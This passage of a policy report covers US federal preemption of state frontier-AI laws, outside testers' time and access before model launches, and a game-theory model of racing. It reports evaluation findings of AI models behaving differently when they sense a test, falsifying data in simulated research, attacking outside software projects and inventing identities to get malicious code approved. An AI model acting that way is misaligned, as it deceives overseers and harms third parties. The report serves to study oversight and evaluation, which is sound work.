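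Negotiators cut the moratorium from ten years to five, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that count suggests, because even the moratorium's main advocate, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once the deal had failed.

Republican leaders tried again in December to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They dropped the attempt after objections from state lawmakers, parents, unions and religious leaders, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in".

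### The December order and the Colorado case

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states. It told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider how their own powers might override state rules. The order did not suspend any state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

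The order cited Colorado's AI law as an example of bad state regulation. Colorado had passed the law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one the following month. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, published in October, still presented Colorado as the test case for the dispute between the states and Washington.

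The case is a poor test for laws about frontier models. Colorado's law concerned how employers and lenders use AI, while SB 53 concerns what developers disclose about catastrophic risk. A ruling that discrimination rules go too far would not affect SB 53, but a ruling about compelled speech could threaten it, because SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a law barring states from regulating AI development, arguing that it crosses state borders and affects national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI, so a law on these terms would remove the duties that states impose on AI developers without making anyone responsible for replacing them.

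### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

The first detailed bill offered more in exchange. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) presents it as a response to the White House's request. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a bill with preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her.

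The draft would give frontier developers duties similar to those in SB 53, but would exempt developers with $50 million or less in revenue from all of them. SB 53 requires transparency reports from those smaller developers.

The draft requires much more outside checking than the two state laws do. Every six months, a large developer would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". The auditors would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. They would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, judged by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. CAISI could order extra audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model. It would also get a statutory basis and up to $100 million a year.

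The audits happen on fixed dates, regardless of when models are released. Heron, for example, could enter public use without anyone's approval the week after one audit and stay there for most of six months before the next.

In return, the draft would prohibit any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed the laws that would be preempted, including a California law that makes developers summarise their training data and part of another on watermarks. The document said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

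The draft's wording does not match those intentions well. It would not displace state rules on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company makes a model available to others, so California could argue that this requirement would still apply. The draft's general definition of deployment refers to a third party, but the preemption section defines deploying a model as making it "available for use", without mentioning one. Read literally, this means a company deploys a model as soon as its own staff can use it, so California's rules on internal use might still apply too.

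The Future of Privacy Forum expects similar disputes about laws on other subjects. A rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public is fairly easy to classify as a deployment rule, but one that requires a company to train or test a chatbot differently before release is much harder to classify.

Timing was a more practical weakness, because the ban on state laws would have taken effect immediately, while companies would have had a year to publish a federal framework and hire their first auditors. CAISI would have had 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Everything, including the ban, would have expired three years after enactment, so the audits would have run for about two years, enough for four or five rounds.

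House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. The Institute for Law & AI thought that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that narrower preemption combined with stronger federal powers would be a good first step.

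### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised and much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who has begun training a model above 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A large developer, which has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, must also publish a framework, report catastrophic risks from internal use and have its compliance audited by an outsider every year. A very large developer, which has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion, must retain a licensed organisation to continuously assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

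The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No other American law or bill discussed here contains this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed if the facts still justified it. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order.

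Such an order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The government could therefore stop a company from distilling a suspended Heron into a smaller model, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would prevent.

This emergency power to halt a model would help only if officials learned of the danger in time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, but only very large developers must keep such an auditor. Heron's maker, with $800 million in yearly revenue, is not one of them. Someone would have to discover the pathogen instructions another way, and officials would then have to decide whether a model that can help an amateur build a weapon poses an "imminent" risk even if no amateur has tried to build one yet.

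According to the summary, these orders would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would benefit because the bill would provide for published standards and a hearing. The Commerce Department's June letter about Mythos and Fable came with neither. The department could still try to justify a similar letter on other national security grounds.

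The revised bill would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, but the preemption would no longer expire. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve state laws on the use of AI, on minors and on what states buy for themselves.

The word "new" is ambiguous. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, describes it as taking precedence over new state laws. Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which predate the bill. Those statutes would survive if "new" means passed after the federal law, but not if it means anything beyond the federal duties. Congress could settle the meaning in one sentence. Otherwise, a company would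 have a strong reason to ask a court to do so.

ARI acknowledged that the sponsors had addressed some critics' concerns, but objected that preemption would begin immediately while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The sponsors gave the government 180 days to write the licensing rules, and auditors would then have to apply, get their licences and start work. In principle, Congress could solve this by delaying preemption of each state duty until the corresponding federal duty is in operation.

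The bill also lets officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. As training becomes more efficient, more of the most capable models each year would fall below a threshold that can only rise. California could not easily cover those models by setting a lower threshold, because a company would argue that this was one of the new obligations the federal law forbids.

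The House has not voted on the bill. The September record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### Duties lost and gained

To show how preemption affects outside review, the table compares the two state laws, duty by duty, with what would have remained under the 2025 moratorium and what the two later proposals would put in their place.

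| Duty | SB 53 and RAISE Act | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Revenue above $500 million | None | Revenue above $500 million, after up to a year | Large developers |
| Transparency report at release | All frontier developers | None | Revenue above $50 million | All frontier developers |
| Reports on risks from internal use | Summaries every three months, or on another agreed schedule | None | A channel for reports, but no stated duty to use it | Large developers |
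| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | All frontier developers |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every six months for large developers | Yearly for large developers; continuous assessment for very large ones |
| Outside testing before release | None | None | None | None |
| Power to suspend a dangerous model | None | None | None | Emergency orders |
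| End of preemption | Does not apply | After ten years, later cut to five | After three years | No end date |

The table shows no state requirement for testing before release, so preemption would not abolish mandatory safety testing.

The June draft would still have dropped the duty to send regular summaries of internal risks. These summaries are the only routine information any American government receives about models that the public has never seen. The draft creates a confidential channel for such reports but does not require companies to send them. The FRONTIER Act restored the duty for large developers.

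The federal proposals would improve incident reporting in some respects. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable, and Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists loss of control without mentioning harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report its July break-in at Hugging Face under either proposal, though California's law did not cover it. The June draft omitted cases where a model deceives its own developer, which the state laws cover, but the FRONTIER Act restored them. The June draft would also have removed New York's 72-hour deadline for most incidents.

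The result depends heavily on the company. Suppose Heron's maker has spent $900 million on AI development in three years. With $800 million in yearly revenue, it counts as a large developer in California, so it must publish a framework and send the state summaries of its internal risks. It would fall just short of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold, so it would keep only the basic duties and nobody outside would audit it. If it spent another $100 million, it would face a yearly audit that neither state law imposes. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are far above every threshold, would face considerably more outside scrutiny than they do now.

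The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the bill requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits but lacks the federal proposals' licensing system for auditors. It was awaiting the governor's signature in June, and by July Trahan's office was listing it among the state statutes that the FRONTIER Act targeted. If the FRONTIER Act displaced SB 315, the federal audit would replace the state's requirement for outside review rather than add to it.

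California may go further. A federal ban on new state auditing and verification requirements would probably stop most of the independent testing that Newsom's office recommended in November. The strongest objection to preemption therefore concerns laws that states have not yet passed.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption first point to the cost of complying with fifty different sets of state rules. A large company can employ lawyers in every state, but a start-up with twenty people cannot, and it may drop a product instead. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both proposals, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

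The argument is persuasive for laws on chatbots, hiring tools and generated images, which thousands of small companies have to follow. It is weaker for frontier models. A company that can pay for a training run of more than 10^26 operations is rarely small, and the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act begin at $500 million in revenue. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and another sponsor, praised the FRONTIER Act for covering only a "handful of companies". Those companies are also best able to handle several states' rules.

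State laws on frontier AI conflict very little so far. New York rewrote its act to resemble California's, and the clearest remaining difference is how quickly a company must report an incident. A company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline. The state laws would become a burden if their audit requirements differed, so that one model had to be audited several times by different methods. This could happen if other states follow Illinois in requiring audits, and it is the best reason to settle on a national audit before they do.

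Supporters' second argument is about national security. They say agencies with classified information should judge whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power station, and California's Office of Emergency Services has little of that information. Spies could also steal reports on a model's weaknesses from more places if more governments held them. The June draft opens its preemption section by calling the development of AI models a matter of national economic significance and international competitiveness.

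These are good reasons for federal testing, but they don't require ending state disclosure. The NSA can test a model's hacking ability while California requires its developer to publish a safety framework. The security argument is strongest against a state that demands the model itself or detailed results about weapons, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act demands either.

Another argument for displacing state laws is democratic, because Congress represents everyone those laws affect. Companies rarely build a separate model for one state, so California's legislature in effect sets rules for people in Texas and Ohio who never voted for it. Opponents can answer that Congress could have acted already and has not.

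CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives supporters of preemption a more modest argument. It finds that the state laws already enacted mostly reflect what the leading companies already do, and that they could serve as a blueprint for a federal law that preempts them. If so, the federal law would add little burden for the industry and would preserve most of what the states have enacted. CSIS also finds disagreement about definitions and scope, and warns that such details have been serious obstacles to legislation before.

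### The case for leaving the states alone

Opponents reply that the state laws are the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier models. The White House Accord and testing under the June order are both voluntary. If Congress cancels the state laws without an equal replacement, a company that breaks its published safety promises will face no penalty designed for that purpose. This objection applies to both the 2025 moratorium and the March framework. The FRONTIER Act largely answers it for the biggest companies, once its duties take effect.

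Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current "floor" on state legislation into a "federal ceiling". A floor lets states set stricter rules than the national minimum, as they can with the minimum wage, and a ceiling would prevent that. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" and said states had acted as a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled.

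Congress also acts slowly. It took more than a year to get from a failed moratorium to a bill that has not had a vote. A federal rule that was well designed in 2026 might be obsolete by 2028, and no state would be allowed to fix it.

An expiry date for preemption is a partial answer because it forces Congress to reconsider the policy. But the June draft's expiry date covered the audits as well as the preemption. If Congress had done nothing by 2029, the states would have regained their powers, but the federal audits would have ended. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem because neither its duties nor its preemption expires. Congress could make only the preemption expire, which would give companies that want uniform rules a reason to support renewal.

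Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, proposed a different standard. He praised the June draft for its attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national law "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The table shows how hard this standard is to apply. The FRONTIER Act is more protective than SB 53 when applied to OpenAI but less protective when applied to a company like Heron's maker, and there is no agreed way to weigh the gain against the loss.

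A federal floor would avoid the problem. Congress could require yearly audits everywhere and let New York keep its 72-hour deadline and Illinois its own audit. Companies would not get the uniformity that most of them want from a federal law. To limit the burden, Congress could make states accept the federal audit as proof of compliance with any state requirement it covers, so that companies would need a state audit only for the rest.

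### The money on each side

The defence bill fight came amid what *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* called a "$150 million war" over the states' right to regulate AI. Most of that money supported preemption. Leading the Future, a political action committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports a single national framework, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support candidates in state elections.

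Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, planned to raise $50 million for a rival network called Public First. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy arm. Carson therefore speaks both for ARI, which analyses bills, and for a campaign partly funded by one of the regulated companies. ARI also pressured individual members of Congress. In the week the June draft appeared, it launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation".

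The developers' positions differ more than the totals indicate. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation, and by September 2026 it was lobbying for mandatory national requirements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt. Anthropic would accept a federal law that replaces state laws, but only if its safeguards are strong enough.

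Each company's position fits its interests to some extent. Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 requires, so the law required few changes from it and also bound its competitors. OpenAI faces more legislation in more states as its products spread, so it gains more from uniform rules. Some of the industry's richest backers spent money seeking preemption, including at a time when no federal duties were on offer. Their spending does not show that they wanted to escape outside testing, since no state required any.

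### After the midterms

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

A ban on state AI laws with nothing in return now looks very unlikely to pass, but a trade is still possible. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors are Democrats, and one of them, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called it "not perfect" but a step in the right direction. The new majorities can demand more in exchange for preemption than Trahan got, such as audits for smaller developers or federal minimum standards that states can exceed. They would still need 60 votes in the Senate for most bills and the signature of a president who has been trying to stop state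 AI laws for a year.

Bills that Congress does not pass by the end of its term lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress takes office. From then on, any preemption bill will have to displace duties that companies are already carrying out in both California and New York.

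## How much time and access do outside testers get before a launch?

Because no American law requires outside testing before release, the developer usually decides how many days testers get and how much of the model they can examine. The exact figures published for 2026 range from three to eight days, and for many models nobody has published a figure. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations.

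### Testing windows in 2026

Developers usually describe outside tests in their system cards, and some testers publish their own accounts. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen that quotes the system cards. These figures are less certain than the rest because miclchen researched the list with an AI model, checked only some entries and advises readers to consult the originals. The entries for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the entry for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from its tester, METR (2026). The last row is based on a Financial Times story summarised by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

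| Model and release | Outside tester | Time before release | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | UK AISI | 3 working days | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Two successive early versions |
| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, preview on 26 June | METR | Unclear | Final version, a version without refusals, full written reasoning |
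| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Apollo Research | 3 days | Near-final version, with visible reasoning for two days |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | "Limited", no figure | Included written reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | No figure | Versions with and without refusals on biology |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four red-teaming companies | No figure | Protected model, with feedback on which safeguard blocked an attack |
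| Claude Mythos 5.1, by early September | UK AISI | None | None |

Outside testers often have less time for testing than these figures suggest. A team that gets a model seven days before launch also has to connect its tests to the model, check the results and write them up in that time, and the developer needs time to act on the findings.

Mythos 5.1 had some outside testing. Anthropic reports that METR tested how well the model underlying both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 could speed up AI research. That is a different subject from hacking, which UK AISI is best known for testing. A year earlier, according to Ticong, Anthropic had given British government researchers model versions from several stages of development, internal security information and data from its safeguards. The Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and neither side said the relationship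 was over.

Two weeks later, Kelly (2026) covered reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get new models from either company. Within days, Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that both companies were expanding their work with third-party evaluators. Both reports can be true, because a company can invite more testers while dropping the one with the most expertise in a particular danger.

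### Earlier windows

Testing time has both risen and fallen since late 2024. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and a week with an early version of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It then spent three weeks each on o3 and GPT-5, and received GPT-5 four weeks before release. It had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 that month and three working days with its successor in February 2026.

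Testing time appears to have peaked in mid-2025, at least among tests with published dates. It's unclear from these figures whether METR's time has shrunk since then, because the short windows in 2026 were for other testers. Developers and testers may also count time differently. OpenAI described METR's work on o3 as 15 days, while METR described it as three weeks, and both are right if OpenAI was counting working days.

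The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies in November 2025, based partly on their answers to a survey. The longest continuous access any outsider had before a release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. The institute listed UK AISI and Apollo Research as testers for Anthropic but didn't give the length of their access. It recorded no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.ai reported allowing unlimited queries to a version of its model without refusals, and working on "general safety issues" with an academy under China's industry ministry.

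xAI comes out best on length, but it did not name its testers, and neither did Google DeepMind. Nobody can ask an unnamed tester whether five weeks was enough or what it found. OpenAI's shorter period is easier to check because it named nine organisations, and METR published a full report. On timing OpenAI did worse, since its outside tests of GPT-5 ended after most of its staff could already use the model, whereas xAI said that its tests came first.

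### What each kind of access lets a tester find

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the model's workings or lets them train it further on data they choose. White-box access lets them inspect and change the model's internal states directly.

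Testers have the least access when they can use only the public interface. Suppose they ask the public version of Heron how to grow a pathogen and it refuses. They learn that it refuses that question, but not whether it could answer it. One of OpenAI's own tests of Astra has the same problem. On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. OpenAI uses the expert level, 80%, as a warning line, so testers can't tell from the public version whether the model is above or below it. They can find out with a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse.

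The reasoning that a model writes before answering can show why it behaved well. Apollo Research found that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, wrote about being tested in 50.6% of samples. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently with customers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the passages where o3 speculated about a test. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Ordinary users can't edit a model's reasoning in this way.

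Written reasoning is becoming less informative, though. UK AISI estimated that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems with a "time horizon" of about 31 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, so what it writes is a less reliable record of how it reached an answer.

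Fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. This helps testers estimate more accurately what a determined person could get the model to do. Testers especially need to fine-tune the model when customers will be able to do so, or when the developer plans to publish the weights.

Access to a model's internal states can reveal awareness of being tested, even when the model never writes it down. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview this way, it found signs of such awareness in 6.5% of cases, although the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but Anthropic's figures support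 it.

Testers who have a model's weights get all of this on their own computers. Developers of closed models can offer most of the same research tools through a controlled interface, without handing over a file that someone could steal.

A limit on the number of queries can matter as much as the depth of access. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If each run is independent, a tester has about a 16% chance of seeing this at least once in 100 runs, and needs roughly 1,760 runs for a 95% chance. Apollo could find the behaviour in three days because it had a high query allowance for two of them. Some kinds of grey-box access reduce the number of runs needed by showing testers the probability the model gives to each possible next word, so they can measure how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear.

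Charnock and colleagues propose matching testers' access to the type of release. Black-box access and basic information might suffice for a minor update, grey-box access would suit a significant jump in ability, and white-box access would suit a step change or a release decision that depends on the test results. OpenAI judged Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, which is arguably a step change. Yet OpenAI mentions neither fine-tuning nor access to internal states in its account of the outside tests. By this scale, most of Astra's outside testers had the access suited to a minor update, although access to the written reasoning and to versions without refusals was generous for that level.

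### Late starts, early versions and missing cards

A company can allow an outside test but weaken it, most simply by starting it late. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, when it had previously given them months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Some testers had longer that spring, including METR, which had access to o3 for what it described as "only three weeks".

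Apollo Research reached no conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 because it started testing late. It received its first version of the model on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch. It expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and released the model. Such disclosures help readers judge the evidence but don't add to it. Anthropic had also acknowledged giving UK AISI and Apollo "fairly short notice" for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the previous autumn.

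Testers may also examine a different version from the one the public gets. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5. With GPT-5.5, the safeguards differed, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed a problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for hacking, but UK AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration. Two months later, METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is an improvement, at least for that tester.

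A developer can release a model to the public as a "preview" before anyone has reported on its safety. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" release and published its first model card, a short counterpart to a system card, about three weeks later. Google said it intended to publish the card once the model was generally available. But users can get help with an attack from an experimental model as easily as from a generally available one.

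A preview can also allow more time for testing. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, and it kept testing the model before the wider release two weeks later. The system card was ready when the preview began. The difference from Google's case is that fewer people could use the model while testing continued.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The company now documents smaller changes more fully. In August 2026 it published an addendum for updates to GPT-5.6, and in September it added two smaller GPT-6 models to Astra's card. Documentation is still incomplete for "Pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer. GPT-5.4's card covered only the "Thinking" version. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that it generally applies the ordinary model's results to Pro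 and tests Pro separately where the extra computing could change the risk.

Anthropic assesses its less capable models partly by comparing them with models it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its judgement on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5. This saves work and is usually reasonable for dangerous abilities, but it is less reliable for behaviour, because a weaker model can behave worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk that the model pursues goals of its own as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

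xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card and published one about six weeks later. An adviser to the company, Dan Hendrycks, said in the meantime that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, which outsiders had no way to check. California's SB 53 has since made such a delay unlawful for models above its compute threshold, even if the company calls the release experimental. A card published on time can still describe a very short test.

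### The developers' reasons

Outside testing takes work from both the developer and the testers. Anthropic has said that its early collaboration with METR required significant science and engineering support, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico in 2024 that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Someone on the testers' side recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models at the time, and that both organisations kept changing their contact people. These are ordinary problems for young organisations, and they should matter less now that the same groups have tested many models.

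Practice also helps testers get more out of a short window. The companies that tried to break Astra's safeguards had worked on several earlier launches and already knew OpenAI's policies and criteria. Testers who start with a finished set of tests can learn more in three days than they would in three weeks spent building one. UK AISI, for example, found in its limited time that Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises whose instructions did not mention the internet.

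Security is a stronger reason to limit access. According to Charnock and colleagues, a tester with grey-box access may be able to work out parts of a model's design, and notes on how to defeat its safeguards would be valuable to criminals. They think developers can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, audit trails and testing on their own premises, as other industries do.

The tests themselves can be dangerous. In summer 2026, UK AISI ran 122 hacking tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one test, an agent made up identities to win approval for malicious code that it wanted to add to a genuine open-source project. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment. Such incidents are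 a good reason to delay a test until the setting is secure, but they would justify releasing the model without that test only if the release could not cause similar harm.

Longer testing windows can also make results less accurate, because the developer may keep training the model after handing it over. For internal use, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and use that version only for safety testing until a fixed period has passed. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. The same rule could apply to public releases, where the hash would prove that the tested and released weights were identical, but not that the safeguards around them were, which was the problem with GPT-5.5.

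Developers can also point out that testing continues after launch. UK AISI, for example, is still investigating whether Astra attacked outside projects only because it recognised that it was in a simulation. If a model is closed, its developer can quickly add a safeguard in response to a new finding, but this can't undo what people have already done with the model.

### What short tests miss

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. They can run public benchmarks and tests they already have, but they usually lack time to design a test for a new ability, build the software that lets the model work at its best, or repeat a test that failed. Testers can therefore miss dangerous abilities, or overstate them because they have no time to check a surprising result.

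OpenAI's own work on Astra shows how long one serious experiment takes. Its experts let the model search for unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. The total of 41 hours, not counting the experts' time, is more than half of a three-day window. The 25-day laboratory trial that exposed Heron was longer than any window in the table.

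Mistakes in the tests also take time to find. OpenAI discovered that some early versions of Astra had inferred part of the answer to a biology test from the name of a setting in the test software. OpenAI also corrected its published health scores 19 days after launch because it had configured the test wrongly. Outsiders with three days and less knowledge of the model are unlikely to be better at finding such mistakes.

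Astra's testers acknowledged these limits. UK AISI could not complete its tests of whether the model could evade monitoring during long tasks. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the model often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had little time. A reader told only that Apollo had tested Astra and found little misbehaviour would be more reassured than Apollo's conclusion justifies.

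It is not known how typical these testing periods are. miclchen's list includes only models whose developer or testers published a duration, and companies may be more willing to publish long periods than short ones. The government access of up to 30 days under the June 2026 order is even harder to assess because the framework has not been published. No one has measured how much more testers find in four weeks than in one. To do that, a developer would have to give two equally skilled teams the same version of a model for different lengths of time and publish what each found.

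## Does competition make companies cut testing short?

Outside testers often get only a few days with a new model, and a common explanation is that companies are racing each other to launch. Competition has affected what companies promise. Anthropic gave it as a reason for withdrawing a safety commitment in February 2026. The evidence that competition shortened any particular test is much weaker.

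### The race argument in numbers

Suppose two companies are preparing competing models. If both test fully, each gains $600 million. If one cuts its testing short and launches first, it gains $900 million and the other gains $200 million. If both cut testing short, neither gets a head start and both lose customers over faults they missed, so each gains $300 million.

Each company gains more by cutting testing short, whatever its rival does. Cutting brings it 9 instead of 6 if the rival tests fully, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival also cuts. Both companies therefore cut and gain 3 each, although each would have gained 6 if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even managers who want to test may cut, because a company that tests alone loses sales without making its rival's model safer.

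Liability for harm, customers who pay for safety, or a rule that binds both companies could change the numbers. The table shows what one company gains in each case.

| Change | Both test | It alone cuts | It alone tests | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| A fine of 4 for cutting | 6 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Liability with an expected cost of 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Customers move 4 in business from a company that cuts to one that tests | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

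With any of these changes, full testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The fine has to exceed 3 to achieve this, or 6 if the regulator catches only half the offenders. The liability figure assumes that cutting testing short creates a 10% chance of an accident that costs other people 40. A company with assets of 20 could not pay in full, so it would expect to lose 2 and would still cut testing short if its rival tested fully. Liability is therefore a weak deterrent against catastrophes. Customers can reward testing only if they know which companies did it, which they could learn from outside review.

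Companies also compete again with every new model. Suppose each company tests fully until the other cuts testing short, then cuts its own testing in every later round. A company that cuts first gains 3 extra now and loses 3 in every later round, so it gains nothing overall if there is always at least an even chance of another round. This deters cutting only if each company can see whether the other tested. It also fails if the first company to build a sufficiently powerful model could win the market permanently.

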